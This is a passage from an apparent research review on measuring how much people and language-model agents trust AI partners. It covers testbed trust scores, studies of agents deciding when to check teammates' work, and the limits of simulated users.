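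In 15 sessions with a total of 144 steps, the observers recorded 25 events that lowered the system's score. The user's score didn't change after 16 of them. Participants might have missed the flaws, noticed them but thought them unimportant, or lost too little trust to reject an answer, and the scores don't show which. Participants also saw both scores on screen while they worked, so the measurement itself gave them guidance on how much to trust the chatbot.

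Some of the results follow from how the testbed works. Every participant was in "undertrust" before the first answer because the system's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test. Correcting the chatbot narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust because a correction automatically raised the system's score. The user's own score rose in only three of the six. Ding and colleagues state that they did not design the study to establish causes or generalise to other users.

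Any evaluation of slips has to match each reaction to the answer that caused it. The testbed lowered the system's score before the participant saw the flawed answer, so the log briefly recorded overtrust even when the participant was about to react.

Another new approach uses language models in place of human users. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) let AI agents pay to check a teammate's work and measured trust by how much less they checked a teammate with a good record. The more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. After one failure they checked more, and trust returned more slowly than it had formed. Several failures close together had a longer-lasting effect than the same number spread out.

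*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models make the best use of such evidence. Its 324 scenarios specify how a partner behaves and what every action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three in 96.9% of scenarios. Other models tested their partners too often. In 32 scenarios where a test cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times.

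The method scores whether a reaction goes in the right direction separately from whether it is the right size. Across 36 pairs of partner histories, Sonnet changed its decision exactly when it should have, but both of its decisions were the best available in only 86% of pairs. Researchers could score people's checking the same way if participants also knew the costs and probabilities.

None of this shows how people react. The models in these scenarios were given explicit rules about their partner, whereas a person who has used a chatbot for a year has habits, incomplete memories and perhaps a deadline. The models also differ so much that a researcher could get almost any level of caution by choosing a different one. Before simulated users can stand in for people, they would have to reproduce data from real people that their designers had not used to build them. Matching the average reaction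 would not be enough, because a simulation could do that and still miss the few people whose trust collapses.

Even models trained on human data are imprecise. Dhuliawala and colleagues trained several to predict bets of up to ten cents. The best had an average error of 1.8 cents, compared with 2.9 cents for a model given only the AI's stated confidence, without the person's earlier bets. Including a person's history therefore helps, but the remaining error is larger than the average drop of 1.4 cents in bets after five confidently wrong answers.

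Researchers can use simulated users to test a planned analysis before recruiting anyone. They can simulate some users whose trust falls gradually and others whose trust collapses, then check whether the analysis distinguishes the two groups. If it can't with 20 reports per person, they can lengthen the study.
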